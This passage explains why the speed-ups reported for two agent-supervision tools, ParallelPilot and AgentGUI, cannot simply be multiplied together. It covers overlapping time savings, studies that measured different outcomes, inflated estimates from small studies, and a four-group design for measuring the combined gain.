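That would be true only if each tool sped up the whole job. Suppose a person spends 20 minutes of each hour coordinating agents, 20 looking things up in the agents' logs and 20 deciding what to do. If ParallelPilot speeds up only the coordination and AgentGUI only the lookups, the hour's work takes 12.3 + 12.4 + 20 = 44.7 minutes, so the person works only 1.34 times as fast.

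The combined gain could be smaller still, because ParallelPilot's session summaries and AgentGUI's timeline both help a person get oriented and may save the same time. A dashboard can also reduce the benefit of a good log viewer if it leads the person to run more agents, which leaves less time to open the logs.

The studies also measured different things, so multiplying their figures together would not describe any real job. ParallelPilot's figure is for tickets completed without code review, and AgentGUI's is for answers to questions the researchers supplied. The ethylene plant operators finished scenarios faster, and the MASAI trial reduced the number of second readings of mammograms.

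Small studies with striking results also tend to overstate the true effect, and multiplying their estimates compounds the error. If two tools each appear to raise output by a factor of 1.6 but the true factor is 1.3, then even if the gains do multiply, the combined estimate is about 2.6 when the true figure is about 1.7.

To measure the combined gain from two tools, researchers have to compare people who have neither tool, only the first, only the second, or both, and count how many planted faults each group misses. That takes four groups, but testing every combination of the seven kinds of design described at the start would take 128. It is more practical for a team to compare the combination it plans to use with its present display, first at the current number of systems per person and then at the larger number it hopes to assign.
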